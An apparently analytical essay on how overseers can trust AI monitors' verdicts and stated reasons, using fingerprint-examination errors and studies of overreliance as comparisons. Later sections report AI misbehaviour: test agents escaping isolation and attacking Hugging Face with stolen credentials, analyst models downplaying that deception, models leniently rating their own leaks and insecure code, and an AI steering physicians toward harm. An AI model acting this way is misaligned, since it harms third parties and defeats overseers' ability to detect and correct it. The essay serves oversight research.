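The study's only false match was an extreme case. The examiner had marked 17 minutiae while looking at the mark alone, then deleted 16, moved the other and added 13 new ones. Ten other examiners saw the same pair, and none declared a match. Someone reading only the final version would have seen 14 minutiae and no sign that 13 of them were new.

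Most of the changes were probably innocent. A panel of examiners who reviewed a small sample thought the majority were reasonable. Seeing a print from the same finger can draw attention to real details in a smudged mark, and examiners added more minutiae to same-source pairs even when they called the comparison inconclusive. But the panel also found occasional features that nobody could have detected in the mark without the known print.

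*Measuring What Latent Fingerprint Examiners Consider Sufficient Information for Individualization Determinations* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2014) uses the same data to examine how well the marked points explain the verdicts. The number of corresponding points that examiners marked was strongly associated with their own verdicts, but it was a fairly weak guide to whether another examiner would declare a match. The association would look the same whether the count led to the verdict or the examiner formed a view first and then marked enough points to support it. *Data on the interexaminer variation of minutia markup on latent fingerprints* reports that the points examiners added or deleted were also ones on which their colleagues tended to disagree.

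Some agencies and researchers want examiners to finish documenting the mark before they see any known print, and to record later changes separately. This resembles the locked notes that Tapwal and colleagues gave their AI judges. A monitor could list what the agent did, save the list, and only then score the session. The list might still be selective, but an overseer could see whether the monitor recorded the cited deletion before or after judging the agent suspect.

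### The case for stated reasons

Failing to mention a cue may be a smaller fault than the cue tests suggest. Zaman and Srivastava argued in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (December 2025) that these tests mistake incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. A model's answer comes from a vast number of small calculations, and an explanation a few sentences long must omit most of them. It can therefore leave out a cue and still describe steps that mattered.

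Zaman and Srivastava gave three small models hints such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". When a model switched to the hinted answer, its chain of thought omitted the hint at least 80% of the time. They then tested whether the chains that omitted the hint had still affected the answer. When they replaced the whole chain with an ellipsis, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one, so the reasoning had affected the answer even though it omitted the hint. They also trained the models to forget single steps. For one model, at least half of the chains they could test this way contained a step that affected the answer.

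They also had the models answer the same questions many times. One model mentioned the professor hint at least once in 16 attempts for close to 90% of questions, while the other two stayed below 50%. The extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in formatting or data fields. Even the best result is less reassuring than it sounds, because an overseer normally gets only one explanation. A model with about a 13% chance of mentioning the hint on each attempt would have about a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89).

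The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful reasoning is sound, but it is a better defense of a chain of thought than of an explanation written after the verdict. A chain of thought can influence the answer that follows it, and if deleting the reasoning changes the answer, that shows it did. An explanation written afterwards cannot have influenced the verdict, so the only question is whether it accurately reports what did.

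Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, offer more direct evidence in favour of stated reasons. They also doubt that cue tests have much of a future, because newer models fall for planted cues less often. Their alternative starts from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on similar cases. For example, a model decides that a patient has heart disease and explains why. Other AI models then predict its answer for a slightly different patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

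(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the score is 0.10 / 0.30, or one third. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases involving health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, with scores from 11% to 37%.

Most of that help did not depend on self-knowledge, because another capable model could have supplied it. The researchers replaced each explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the score fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and in all five model families the substitute explanation gave roughly nine tenths of the benefit. The remaining tenth is small but consistent, and it counts against the view of Herrewijnen and colleagues that a model has no access to the process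 behind its own output.

In 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors made wrong predictions when given the explanation. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

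These results make it unreasonable to dismiss stated reasons altogether, but the results are averages over short questions with two possible answers, and AI models, not people, made the predictions. The models that gave the explanations also had no clear motive to mislead. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether a model that was trying to hide something would give equally informative explanations.

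### Faithful reasoning does not guarantee good monitoring

Much monitoring also depends on the monitored agent's own stated reasoning, its chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (November 2026), Li, Ma and colleagues argued that showing this reasoning to be faithful does not show that a monitor can use it, or vice versa.

Their first case study used a model that analysed code for security flaws. Suppressing an internal signal linked to one of its stated reasoning steps changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for randomly chosen signals. This is modest evidence that the written step reflected something the model was using. Three OpenAI models then labelled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect, given the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. Their majority label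 matched the human one 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have matched it 53% of the time.

The jury mostly erred by being too lenient. It labelled only 4 of the three models' 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one of these analyses, the model wrote that a null character, which marks the end of a piece of text in memory, would make a program underestimate the space it needed and write past the end. The jury unanimously accepted this. A human expert rejected it because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character.

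In the second case study, a monitor correctly identified when an authority's hint had changed a model's answer, though only on a small set of cases. But a rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, so the reasoning may have contributed nothing. Seven analyses of the model's internal activity also failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change, and nobody had shown that the reasoning the monitor read was faithful.

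When a monitor's stated reason quotes the agent's plan, the overseer is trusting that the agent wrote what it was really doing, that the monitor understood it, and that the monitor reported what it reacted to. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others, so a developer cannot use a good faithfulness score in place of a detection rate, or the reverse.

### What faithfulness would buy an overseer

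A monitor's stated reason can be worth investigating even if it didn't produce the verdict. For example, if the stated reason is that an agent secretly deleted a failing test, the deletion deserves attention whether or not it caused the monitor to flag the agent.

Faithfulness matters more when the cited fact turns out to be harmless. Suppose the overseer learns that the company had ordered the deletion. If the deletion alone produced the verdict, the overseer can close the case. But if the verdict also depended on the agent reading a password file at step 30, and the monitor did not mention it, closing the case dismisses a correct alarm.

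Closing a case therefore requires a reason that is complete as well as faithful. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) shows how a correct but incomplete reason can fail. A family applying for public housing has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home. Either fact alone disqualifies it. A language model correctly explains that the assets are too high, so the family reduces them, applies again and is refused because of the home. For 37% of the 17,859 explanations that fully covered at least one true reason for a refusal, an applicant who changed everything the explanation cited would still have been refused. These models were explaining decisions made by fixed rules, not their own verdicts, but a monitor can also have several grounds for a flag, each sufficient alone.

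A faithful reason can also be a bad one. Suppose a monitor flags a session because the agent wrote its comments in Russian, and says so. The overseer can discount the flag and tell the developer that the monitor needs fixing. If the monitor instead cited a deleted test, even though the Russian comments caused the flag, the overseer might find the deletion in the log and keep trusting the monitor, without learning that it treats Russian comments as a sign of sabotage.

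## Do explanations help people catch a wrong verdict?

A stated reason helps an overseer catch errors only if it makes right verdicts more believable than wrong ones. If it makes both more believable by the same amount, the overseer accepts more verdicts, including more wrong ones. Researchers call it overreliance when someone accepts a verdict that the available evidence should have led them to reject. They have studied trust in stated reasons among mock jurors, who cannot redo an expert's work, and more recently among people who check AI output.

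### What moves jurors

In *How Jurors Evaluate Fingerprint Evidence* (Garrett and Mitchell, 2013), 1,252 people online, most of them in the United States or India, read about a robbery by a masked gunman. One group learned only that the police had arrested someone nearby. Fifteen other groups also read a fingerprint examiner's testimony, with a different version for each group. Participants rated how likely the defendant was to be the robber, from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely). Those who read testimony also estimated the chance that the defendant had left prints at the scene.

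| Examiner's testimony | Rating of guilt, 1 to 7 | Chance the defendant left the prints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | Not asked |
| A plain match (five wordings) | 4.38 | 63% |
| A match with claims of certainty or rigour (six wordings) | 4.45 | 65% |
| A match, but someone else could have left the print | 3.50 | 49% |
| Inconclusive | 3.03 | 38% |
| The print is not the defendant's | 3.06 | 42% |

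When a fingerprint examiner simply said that the prints matched, participants' ratings of guilt rose by about one standard deviation, a large effect. Adding claims of certainty made almost no difference. An examiner who put the chance of two people sharing a fingerprint at one in 10 to the 86th power did not convince participants significantly more, and neither did one who cited biological uniqueness, probability modelling and a century of experience. About 93% of participants already believed that everyone's fingerprints are unique, which may explain why these claims had so little effect.

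A single added sentence, in which the examiner said that the print could have come from someone else, had a far larger effect. Readers' ratings of guilt were no longer significantly different from those of people who had read no fingerprint evidence. That is an overreaction, because the sentence is true of any print and contains no information about how often examiners are wrong.

In a second experiment, the evidence was less persuasive when the examiner admitted the possibility of error, whether in the main testimony or under cross-examination. But the admission had less effect if the examiner also described the method for comparing prints, even though a description of a method contains no information about its error rate. The same effect is a concern in reports written for overseers.

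Other experiments on wording and cross-examination have produced conflicting results. *Communicating Opinion Evidence in the Forensic Identification Sciences* (McQuiston-Surrett and Saks, 2008) tested bite-mark testimony. According to Garrett and Mitchell, people found "matched" more persuasive than "reasonable scientific certainty", although experts regard the second phrase as stronger. In McQuiston-Surrett and Saks's 2009 experiment on hair comparison, pointing out the method's limits had no effect, whether a lawyer did it in cross-examination or the judge did it in an instruction. Koehler found in 2011 that cross-examination about the risk of error did not weaken a shoeprint expert's testimony, but that an expert who volunteered the risk was less persuasive. Defence lawyers therefore can't count on cross-examination to correct an overconfident expert.

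Koehler, Saks and two colleagues then directly compared the influence of testing and experience in two experiments published in 2016, which Palo Alto University's *Experience Trumps Science in Influencing Jurors* summarises. In the first, people online read a trial summary of about 700 words that involved either a bite mark or a fingerprint. The researchers varied whether scientists had tested the method, how experienced the examiner was, and how sophisticated the technology was. Readers considered the evidence stronger when the method had been tested, but testing did not affect their judgements of guilt. The examiner's experience affected both.

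In the second, more realistic experiment, community members watched a filmed fingerprint trial and deliberated as a jury. They still gave more weight to an experienced examiner, but whether anyone had tested the method no longer made a clear difference. PCAST had just told courts to give testing more weight than experience. The experiment can't show which part of an examiner's background impressed people, because the researchers varied several parts at once.

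An examiner's experience also seems to affect jurors' opinions of the evidence more than their verdicts. *Study of Juror Judgments* (Martin and Moore, 2018) describes three mock-jury experiments led by Nicholas Schweitzer, one of Koehler's co-authors. In one, the examiner's experience did not appear to change the jury's verdict. In another, an expert conceded that the analysis might contain errors. This made jurors value bite-mark evidence less but find fingerprint evidence more credible, the opposite of what Garrett and Mitchell had found for fingerprints. Schweitzer suspected that the jurors had trusted fingerprints before the trial.

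Prior beliefs matter a good deal. Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020) gave 897 people written testimony about either a fingerprint or a newer technique for comparing voices. The odds of a guilty vote were about seven times as high among those who read the fingerprint testimony. Mitchell and Garrett (2019), in *The impact of proficiency testing information and error aversions*, found that people assume an examiner is proficient unless told otherwise.

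Jurors' own accounts fit this pattern. In *Jurors’ perceptions of Forensic Science Expert Witnesses* (2018), jurors said they judged an expert's credibility by qualifications, confidence, demeanour and government employment. They also said they understood the evidence more deeply when experts explained it as a narrative, and that this was a key factor in finding those experts credible. Jurors who feel they understand the evidence may still be unable to tell when the expert is wrong.

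Jurors may rely on such signs partly because they get no better information. *Auditing the logical sufficiency of expert evidence*, an Australian analysis published in November 2026, found that expert reports and testimony tended to omit or gloss over the expert's ability and whether other experts would agree.

A rival expert had a larger effect than most of these warnings. *Battling to a draw* (Mitchell and Garrett, 2021) tested three kinds of defence expert on 1,716 adults. One explained the general risk of error in comparing fingerprints, the second had examined the print and found it unsuitable for comparison, and the third had examined it and concluded that it wasn't the defendant's. According to CSAFE, a research centre for forensic statistics, all three substantially reduced judgements of guilt, and the two who had examined the print completely cancelled the effect of the prosecution's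 fingerprint evidence. Because participants had no way to tell which expert was right, the experiment shows that disagreement between experts makes people more sceptical, but not whether it makes them more accurate.

### Showing the evidence without the verdict

People who check an AI system are better placed than jurors because they can often look things up, but the early results were still discouraging. Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether or not it was right. In 2024, Schmitt and colleagues found that written explanations could help non-experts spot disinformation but led them to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong.

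In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to find out which part of an AI's output causes the trouble. They built an AI fact-checker and tested it on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with it as the fact-checker's confidence.

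The AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for online workers without any help. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the workers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. It therefore makes sense to send those sentences to people, which leaves the question of what to show them.

The researchers divided workers into ten groups of about 72 and gave nine of the groups different parts of the AI's output. The table shows how often individual workers were right on the 280 sentences. Where the paper gives no figure, the table shows how their accuracy compared with that of unaided workers.

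| What the workers saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0%, no clear change |
| Verdict alone | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Worse |
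| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Worse |
| Two opposing arguments with opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

The fullest explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so they did not improve accuracy overall. Workers relied on them too much, despite warnings in several places that the material could be misleading. Only quotations without reasoning or a verdict significantly raised overall accuracy, to 73.3%.

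A verdict alone appeared to do less harm than a verdict with something to back it up. The contrast is weaker than it looks in the table, because some results I marked as "no clear change" may have come close to the threshold for harm.

 The smallest p-value among them was just above 0.05.

Jain and colleagues then let the AI decide the sentences it was confident about and gave the other 280 to people who saw only the search results and quotations. The combined system was right on 91.3% of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone, so it made about 167 errors instead of 236. When the people had no help, the combined system was right 89.3% of the time.

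Some of that advantage may have come from practice, since workers from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, unaided workers improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences. The full output with verdict and confidence now lowered the odds of a right answer by about 27% overall. An overseer who has become good at reading transcripts may likewise do worse with a monitor's full explanation than without it.

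The quotations were also unusually trustworthy, because software guaranteed that each one appeared on the web page. Even when the AI's verdict was wrong, its quotations may have been sound. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they sorted cases by the final verdict and did not check each piece of evidence. A monitor that cites only the deletion at step 47 and omits the instruction at step 12 would give an overseer accurate quotations that support the wrong verdict.

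### The cost of checking

These results make more sense if people weigh the effort of checking against what it might save them. Jain and colleagues cite work by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), who explained overreliance this way and found that explanations can reduce it. For example, finding the way out of a maze may take several minutes, but following a route that someone else has drawn takes seconds, and a route that runs through a wall is obviously wrong. An explanation that works like the drawn route makes an error easy to catch.

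Suppose a verdict has a chance *w* of being wrong, and acting on a wrong verdict does harm *L*, measured in the same units as effort. Checking the explanation takes effort *c* and reveals a share *k* of the wrong verdicts, so it is worthwhile if *kwL* is greater than *c*. Redoing the whole task takes effort *C* and is worthwhile if *wL* is greater than *C*, assuming it catches every error.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one in ten of a monitor's verdicts is wrong, acting on a wrong one wastes 300 minutes, and reviewing a whole transcript takes 60. Accepting every verdict unchecked wastes an average of 30 minutes per verdict, so a full review takes longer than it saves. Opening the cited log lines takes two minutes. If that exposes 40% of the wrong verdicts, it saves an average of 12 minutes, and a sensible overseer will do it every time. But if the monitor's reason is a paragraph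 about the agent's motives, checking it might mean reading most of the transcript. That could take 50 minutes, which is more than the 30 minutes it could save on average.

An overseer who doesn't check the verdict still has to decide whether to believe it, and an explanation that looks careful and specific makes the monitor seem competent. Jurors seem to treat an examiner's experience as a similar sign of competence.

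The DeepMind results fit this account fairly well. Selected quotations helped, while raw search results, which take more effort to use, did not. Workers who saw two opposing arguments had twice as much text to read as any other group and may have ignored it. Workers who saw a verdict with reasoning could skip the evidence and copy the answer, which workers who saw only quotations could not do.

Expertise should also make checking easier, and some evidence suggests it does. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI tool that explained its assessments of skin conditions. Persuasive explanations made laypeople more likely to trust the AI whether or not it was right. The effect was much weaker in people with more clinical training, but it did not disappear.

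### When experts fail to notice

Expertise offered much less protection against an AI instructed to mislead. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, had 225 physicians from 42 countries make decisions about neurocritical care, a field they all worked in. Each physician unknowingly used the same AI model under two sets of instructions from the researchers, one to steer the physician towards correct decisions and the other towards harmful ones.

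Physicians made the harmful choice at 2% of the targeted decision points with the helpful version and at 49% with the harmful one. Correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%. More experienced physicians were not clearly safer. Of the 190 who made at least one harmful decision with the harmful version, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians in the whole study suspected systematic steering.

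The comparison is between good and bad advice, so it does not show how the physicians would have done alone. The AI could also adapt its arguments to the physician's replies, whereas most monitors send a single report. Still, an overseer should not expect to notice from a monitor's explanation that the monitor is compromised.

Physicians can also fail to notice when an AI is simply malfunctioning. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but it correctly classified 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. For those last ten, they also paired each sound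 with an on-screen picture from a different recording, which was intended as a further clue.

Half of the participants saw the AI's verdict before they heard the recording. The other half had to give their own answer first and could then revise it. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and Buçinca and colleagues had previously found that it could reduce overreliance.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants chose its wrong answer 42% of the time. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed, 18 said they had noticed a change.

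Having participants answer before they saw the AI's verdict, a form of cognitive forcing, did not help. In the last block, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the verdict first. With only 24 people in each group, this gap could be chance, so it does not show that cognitive forcing is harmful. The initial answers of those who answered first stayed about as accurate throughout, but they changed enough correct answers after seeing the verdict to end up less accurate than they were unaided.

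The effort of checking can't explain this, because these participants had already made that effort. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. Participants' confidence in their initial answers did fall sooner than their trust in the system.

Another limit is that only 11 of the trial's 48 participants were experienced physicians, while 18 were final-year medical students. The AI also gave its verdict without a written reason, so the trial does not show whether an explanation would have exposed the fault. It does show that people can abandon a correct judgement because of an AI's verdict and reputation alone. An overseer could make the same mistake when a monitor degrades after an update, especially if the developer still quotes an old detection rate.

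### People who overrule too readily

Overseers can also lose accuracy by rejecting correct verdicts. In the first block of the heart-sound trial, the AI was right 90% of the time and participants who could see its verdicts were right 81% of the time, so they would have done better to accept every verdict. In the DeepMind experiment, when the AI was right, workers who saw its reasoning and verdict still answered wrongly about 14% of the time.

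Attempts to reduce overreliance can also make people less likely to accept correct answers. Jain and colleagues cite earlier studies in which explanations that set out both sides led people to accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. An overseer who rejected every verdict would avoid overreliance but get no benefit from the monitor.

A 2026 review, *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, describes physicians who reject accurate AI suggestions that contradict their first impression and accept inaccurate ones that agree with it. An explanation gives such a reader more to agree or disagree with, but does not make the reader more impartial. A 2026 viewpoint article in *JAMA*, as reported by Medical Economics, goes further and argues that where AI alone consistently outperforms people, having people correct its errors is likely to make the results worse.

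That argument assumes someone has already shown that the AI is better, and it concerns only average accuracy. The DeepMind fact-checker outperformed people overall, but people still improved the results by deciding the cases where its confidence was low. Overseers could likewise review the sessions where a monitor's confidence is lowest, provided that its confidence is a reliable guide to its accuracy.

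Knowing that a verdict came from an AI may change how people treat it. *Humans Monitoring AI* (Parker, 2026) describes an experiment in which education experts reviewed recommended marks for students' work. The recommendations were identical, but some experts believed that an AI had made them and others believed that a person had. When a mark seemed too harsh, those who thought it came from an AI raised it more. This shows that the experts used different standards for the two, but not which standard was right, so the extra corrections may have been improvements.

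Information about past performance might reduce both kinds of error. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) compared five ways of describing an AI's performance in a study of 272 participants. Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve people's decisions, but showing how it had performed on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. Participants did not report understanding the system any better, so the benefit apparently did not depend on an explanation of how it worked.

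An overseer looking at the deleted test could use the same kind of record. For example, the report could state next to the monitor's paragraph that reviewers had investigated 40 earlier flags for deleted tests and found 22 justified. The overseer would then know that this kind of flag is often wrong, which they couldn't learn from the deletion at step 47. The numbers here are invented, and a developer could get real ones only by establishing what had happened in each session.

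## Can a monitor be swayed by what it reads, and does a second opinion help?

An overseer who doubts a flag can ask another monitor to look at the same session. How much the second monitor's agreement strengthens the flag depends on what that monitor knew before it decided, and on how often the two monitors make the same mistakes. Fingerprint examiners had trouble with both in 2004.

### The Madrid fingerprint

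On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag that held detonators. The FBI searched its database, and on 19 March its laboratory declared the print to be that of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. In April the Spanish police told the FBI that the prints did not match, but the laboratory did not re-examine its conclusion, and agents arrested Mayfield on 6 May. Two weeks later the Spanish police traced the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, and the FBI withdrew its match and apologised.

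According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), the FBI learned only after the match that Mayfield was a Muslim and had once represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. Those facts therefore can't explain the original mistake, although they could have made the match harder to doubt.

The main causes were in the comparison itself. Mayfield's print and Daoud's were unusually similar. The first examiner also reasoned in a circle, using details in Mayfield's print to revise what he had seen in the mark from Madrid. He then accepted weak explanations for differences between the print and the mark.

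Three experienced FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert all made the same wrong match. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's follow-up report, *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), describes how the laboratory checked its work at the time. It checked only matches, so the second examiner always knew what the first had concluded. The first examiner could also choose the second. If the second declined to confirm the match, a supervisor could pick someone else without recording the refusal. In that culture, "[t]o disagree was not an expected response".

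The inspectors found too little evidence that this procedure had contributed to the error, partly because the court's expert, who did not work for the laboratory, had made the same match. Two prints that look alike to one competent examiner may well look alike to another. Stephan Cowans served six and a half years for shooting a Boston police officer before DNA evidence cleared him. *More Than Zero* (2005) notes that several experts, including some for the defence, had agreed on the wrong fingerprint match in his case too.

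### Examiners who contradicted themselves

Contextual bias occurs when irrelevant information shifts a judgement. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested for it in five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience, who had agreed to be tested at some unannounced time in the following year. A colleague asked each expert to examine a pair of prints, saying it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Mayfield case. Each pair was actually one that the same expert had declared a match in a real case in 2000.

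The instructions were to ignore the background and judge only the prints. One expert again declared a match. Three now said the prints definitely did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide. Two other experienced examiners, who heard no story about the prints, had confirmed that all five pairs matched.

The study tested only five examiners, and Dror and colleagues had no comparison group look at old prints without the story. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* reports that examiners also change their minds when nobody misleads them. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) put the rate at about 10%. If that rate applied here, the chance that at least four of the five would change their minds would be less than one in 2,000, so the story almost certainly had an effect. But the story was extreme, because it more or less gave the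 experts the answer.

A later experiment by Dror and Charlton used hints like those examiners might hear in ordinary casework. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports that examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements after learning that the suspect had confessed or had a confirmed alibi. That is not far above 10%, and only six examiners took part, so the evidence that everyday hints have an effect is much weaker. The same paper describes DNA analysts who interpreted a mixed sample differently when they knew that one of the suspects had accepted a plea bargain.

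A confession can be good evidence of guilt, but it is irrelevant to whether two prints match. If an examiner lets the confession tip a doubtful comparison, the jury hears about both the confession and a match that partly rests on it, and so counts the same evidence twice.

### Keeping the first answer out of sight

The simplest remedy is to withhold such facts from the examiner. With a monitor, deciding which facts to withhold takes some thought. A monitor judging the deleted test needs to see the notes file with the instruction to delete it, because that file determines whether the deletion was wrong. It does not need to see that another monitor scored the session at 86, or that the same agent set off an alarm last week. The overseer may want to consider the earlier alarm, but can do so separately.

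Another remedy is to have examiners document the mark before they look at any suspect's print. The FBI Laboratory began requiring this after the Mayfield error.

The third remedy is blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know the first one's conclusion. Blinding fails if a laboratory sends only matches for checking, because the second examiner can then infer that conclusion. In 2006 the DOJ Office of the Inspector General wanted the FBI to mix in decoys, pairs of prints that look similar but do not match. FBI staff tried to produce them but found the work difficult and slow. The laboratory instead began blind checks of cases in which an examiner had reached a conclusion about only one print. These included exclusions and inconclusive results, so the checker could not assume a match.

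A supervisor now picks the blind checker from a different team and supplies unmarked photographs instead of the database's screen images, which would reveal that a computer search had proposed the match. Examiners told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that they could not guess the earlier conclusion. All of those interviewed had been involved in at least a few disagreements, which had been extremely unusual before 2004.

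There is some evidence that an independent second look catches errors. In the FBI's black-box study of fingerprint examiners, it would have caught every false match and most of the wrong exclusions, but there were only six false matches. In the Mayfield case, several experts made the same mistake on one pair of prints, although nobody knows whether they all would have if each had worked without knowing the others' conclusions.

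### AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, roughly 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate on its premises for six days, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

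The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the transcripts alone to 10,000 typical novels. Reading one novel a day, a person would need about 27 years to finish. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, often with one agent managing many others. These AI analysts searched the transcripts for particular behaviours, wrote up what they found, and selected a few passages for people to read.

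The analysts produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators tried to check this work by hand, but a message or a line of an agent's reasoning often made little sense without a lot of context. The write-ups were also hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. In practice, the investigators had to defer to the analysts to a substantial extent.

They did catch some errors. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which three to six were real. An early search for deception missed a type of misconduct that a later search found in at least 96 transcripts, and the later search missed some cases too.

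METR also found problems of judgement, with analysts often uncritically adopting the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials in a malicious and deceptive attempt to change private code at Hugging Face. The analyst's account was substantially misleading because it did not clearly say that the act was malicious or deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the behaviour, it replied that the first might have overstated the concern. It reasoned that the agent had approval from "the board", meaning the other agents on the message board, and might have believed that the code's owner approved too.

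Albergotti likens this to excusing a bank robber because the other robbers had approved the job. The second analyst disagreed with the first, so it wasn't simply deferring, but its disagreement made the account worse. An overseer who took a position midway between the two would have been further from the truth than one who read only the first.

The review had little independence as a second opinion, because both analysts ran on the same model and the second evidently knew what the first had said. A blind check would have given a fresh analyst the transcript without the write-up, preferably mixed in with transcripts in which nothing was wrong. Even that might not have been enough, because a fresh analyst could have adopted the agent's viewpoint just as readily.

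The investigators did not see either analyst plainly lie, and had no specific evidence that either had deliberately played down the deception. But they could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied or deliberately misled them elsewhere, and were not confident they would have noticed. They had particular reason to worry because about 5% of the agents involved in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading the transcripts might also have made the analysts more likely to think of colluding with other agents. Apart from any deceit, the investigators expected that errors remained, and that the analysts' chosen stories made the agents look better intentioned, or more impressive and better coordinated, than they were.

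The analysis was more trustworthy where someone could check it against a record. To test whether the transcripts were nearly complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and had an analyst look for the exact action in which an agent wrote each one. It found 93 of them. The analysts also helped estimate when each action took place, and their estimates were within a few minutes of the true times that OpenAI supplied for 20 actions. Even these tasks could go wrong. In an earlier, smaller set of transcripts, the investigators found the source of only three of 15 messages about the attack, while a more detailed search by OpenAI found six.

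Reports that something was absent were harder to check than passages an analyst had found, because a person can open a cited passage but would have to read everything to confirm that nothing else is there. For example, the searches found only rare and weak signs that agents had reasoned about evading detection by people. The investigators cautioned that the searches could have missed much clearer examples, especially if there were only a few.

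METR thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors and written clearer reports, and that better instructions could reduce some of the problems. It also judged that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI. Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation". The investigators did establish the main course of the attack, so Albergotti seems to go too far in taking the episode as evidence against the hope that people can use AI to keep other AI in check. The investigators' conclusions about what the agents intended deserve less confidence, because those depended more on the analysts' judgement.

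### Monitors that judge their own work

A monitor built from a developer's own model may have to judge an action that the same model, or a closely related one, has just taken. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes models more lenient. They kept the action the same and changed where it appeared in the conversation. In one version, a user submitted the action for review in a fresh conversation. In another, the action appeared as the model's own previous turn, and the user then asked the model to rate it.

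The ten models tested tended to rate actions as safer or more correct when the actions appeared to be their own, although not every model did so in every setting. The effect was larger for bad work than for good work, so it made the ratings less informative as well as higher. In a test with software fixes, a model had a 99% chance of scoring a working fix above a broken one in a fresh conversation. That chance fell to 92% when the fix appeared as the model's previous turn, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated the fix in a single response.

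In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a confidential document leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 when it saw the leak in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own act. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. In one coding test, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code that they had written after following malicious instructions planted in the project's files.

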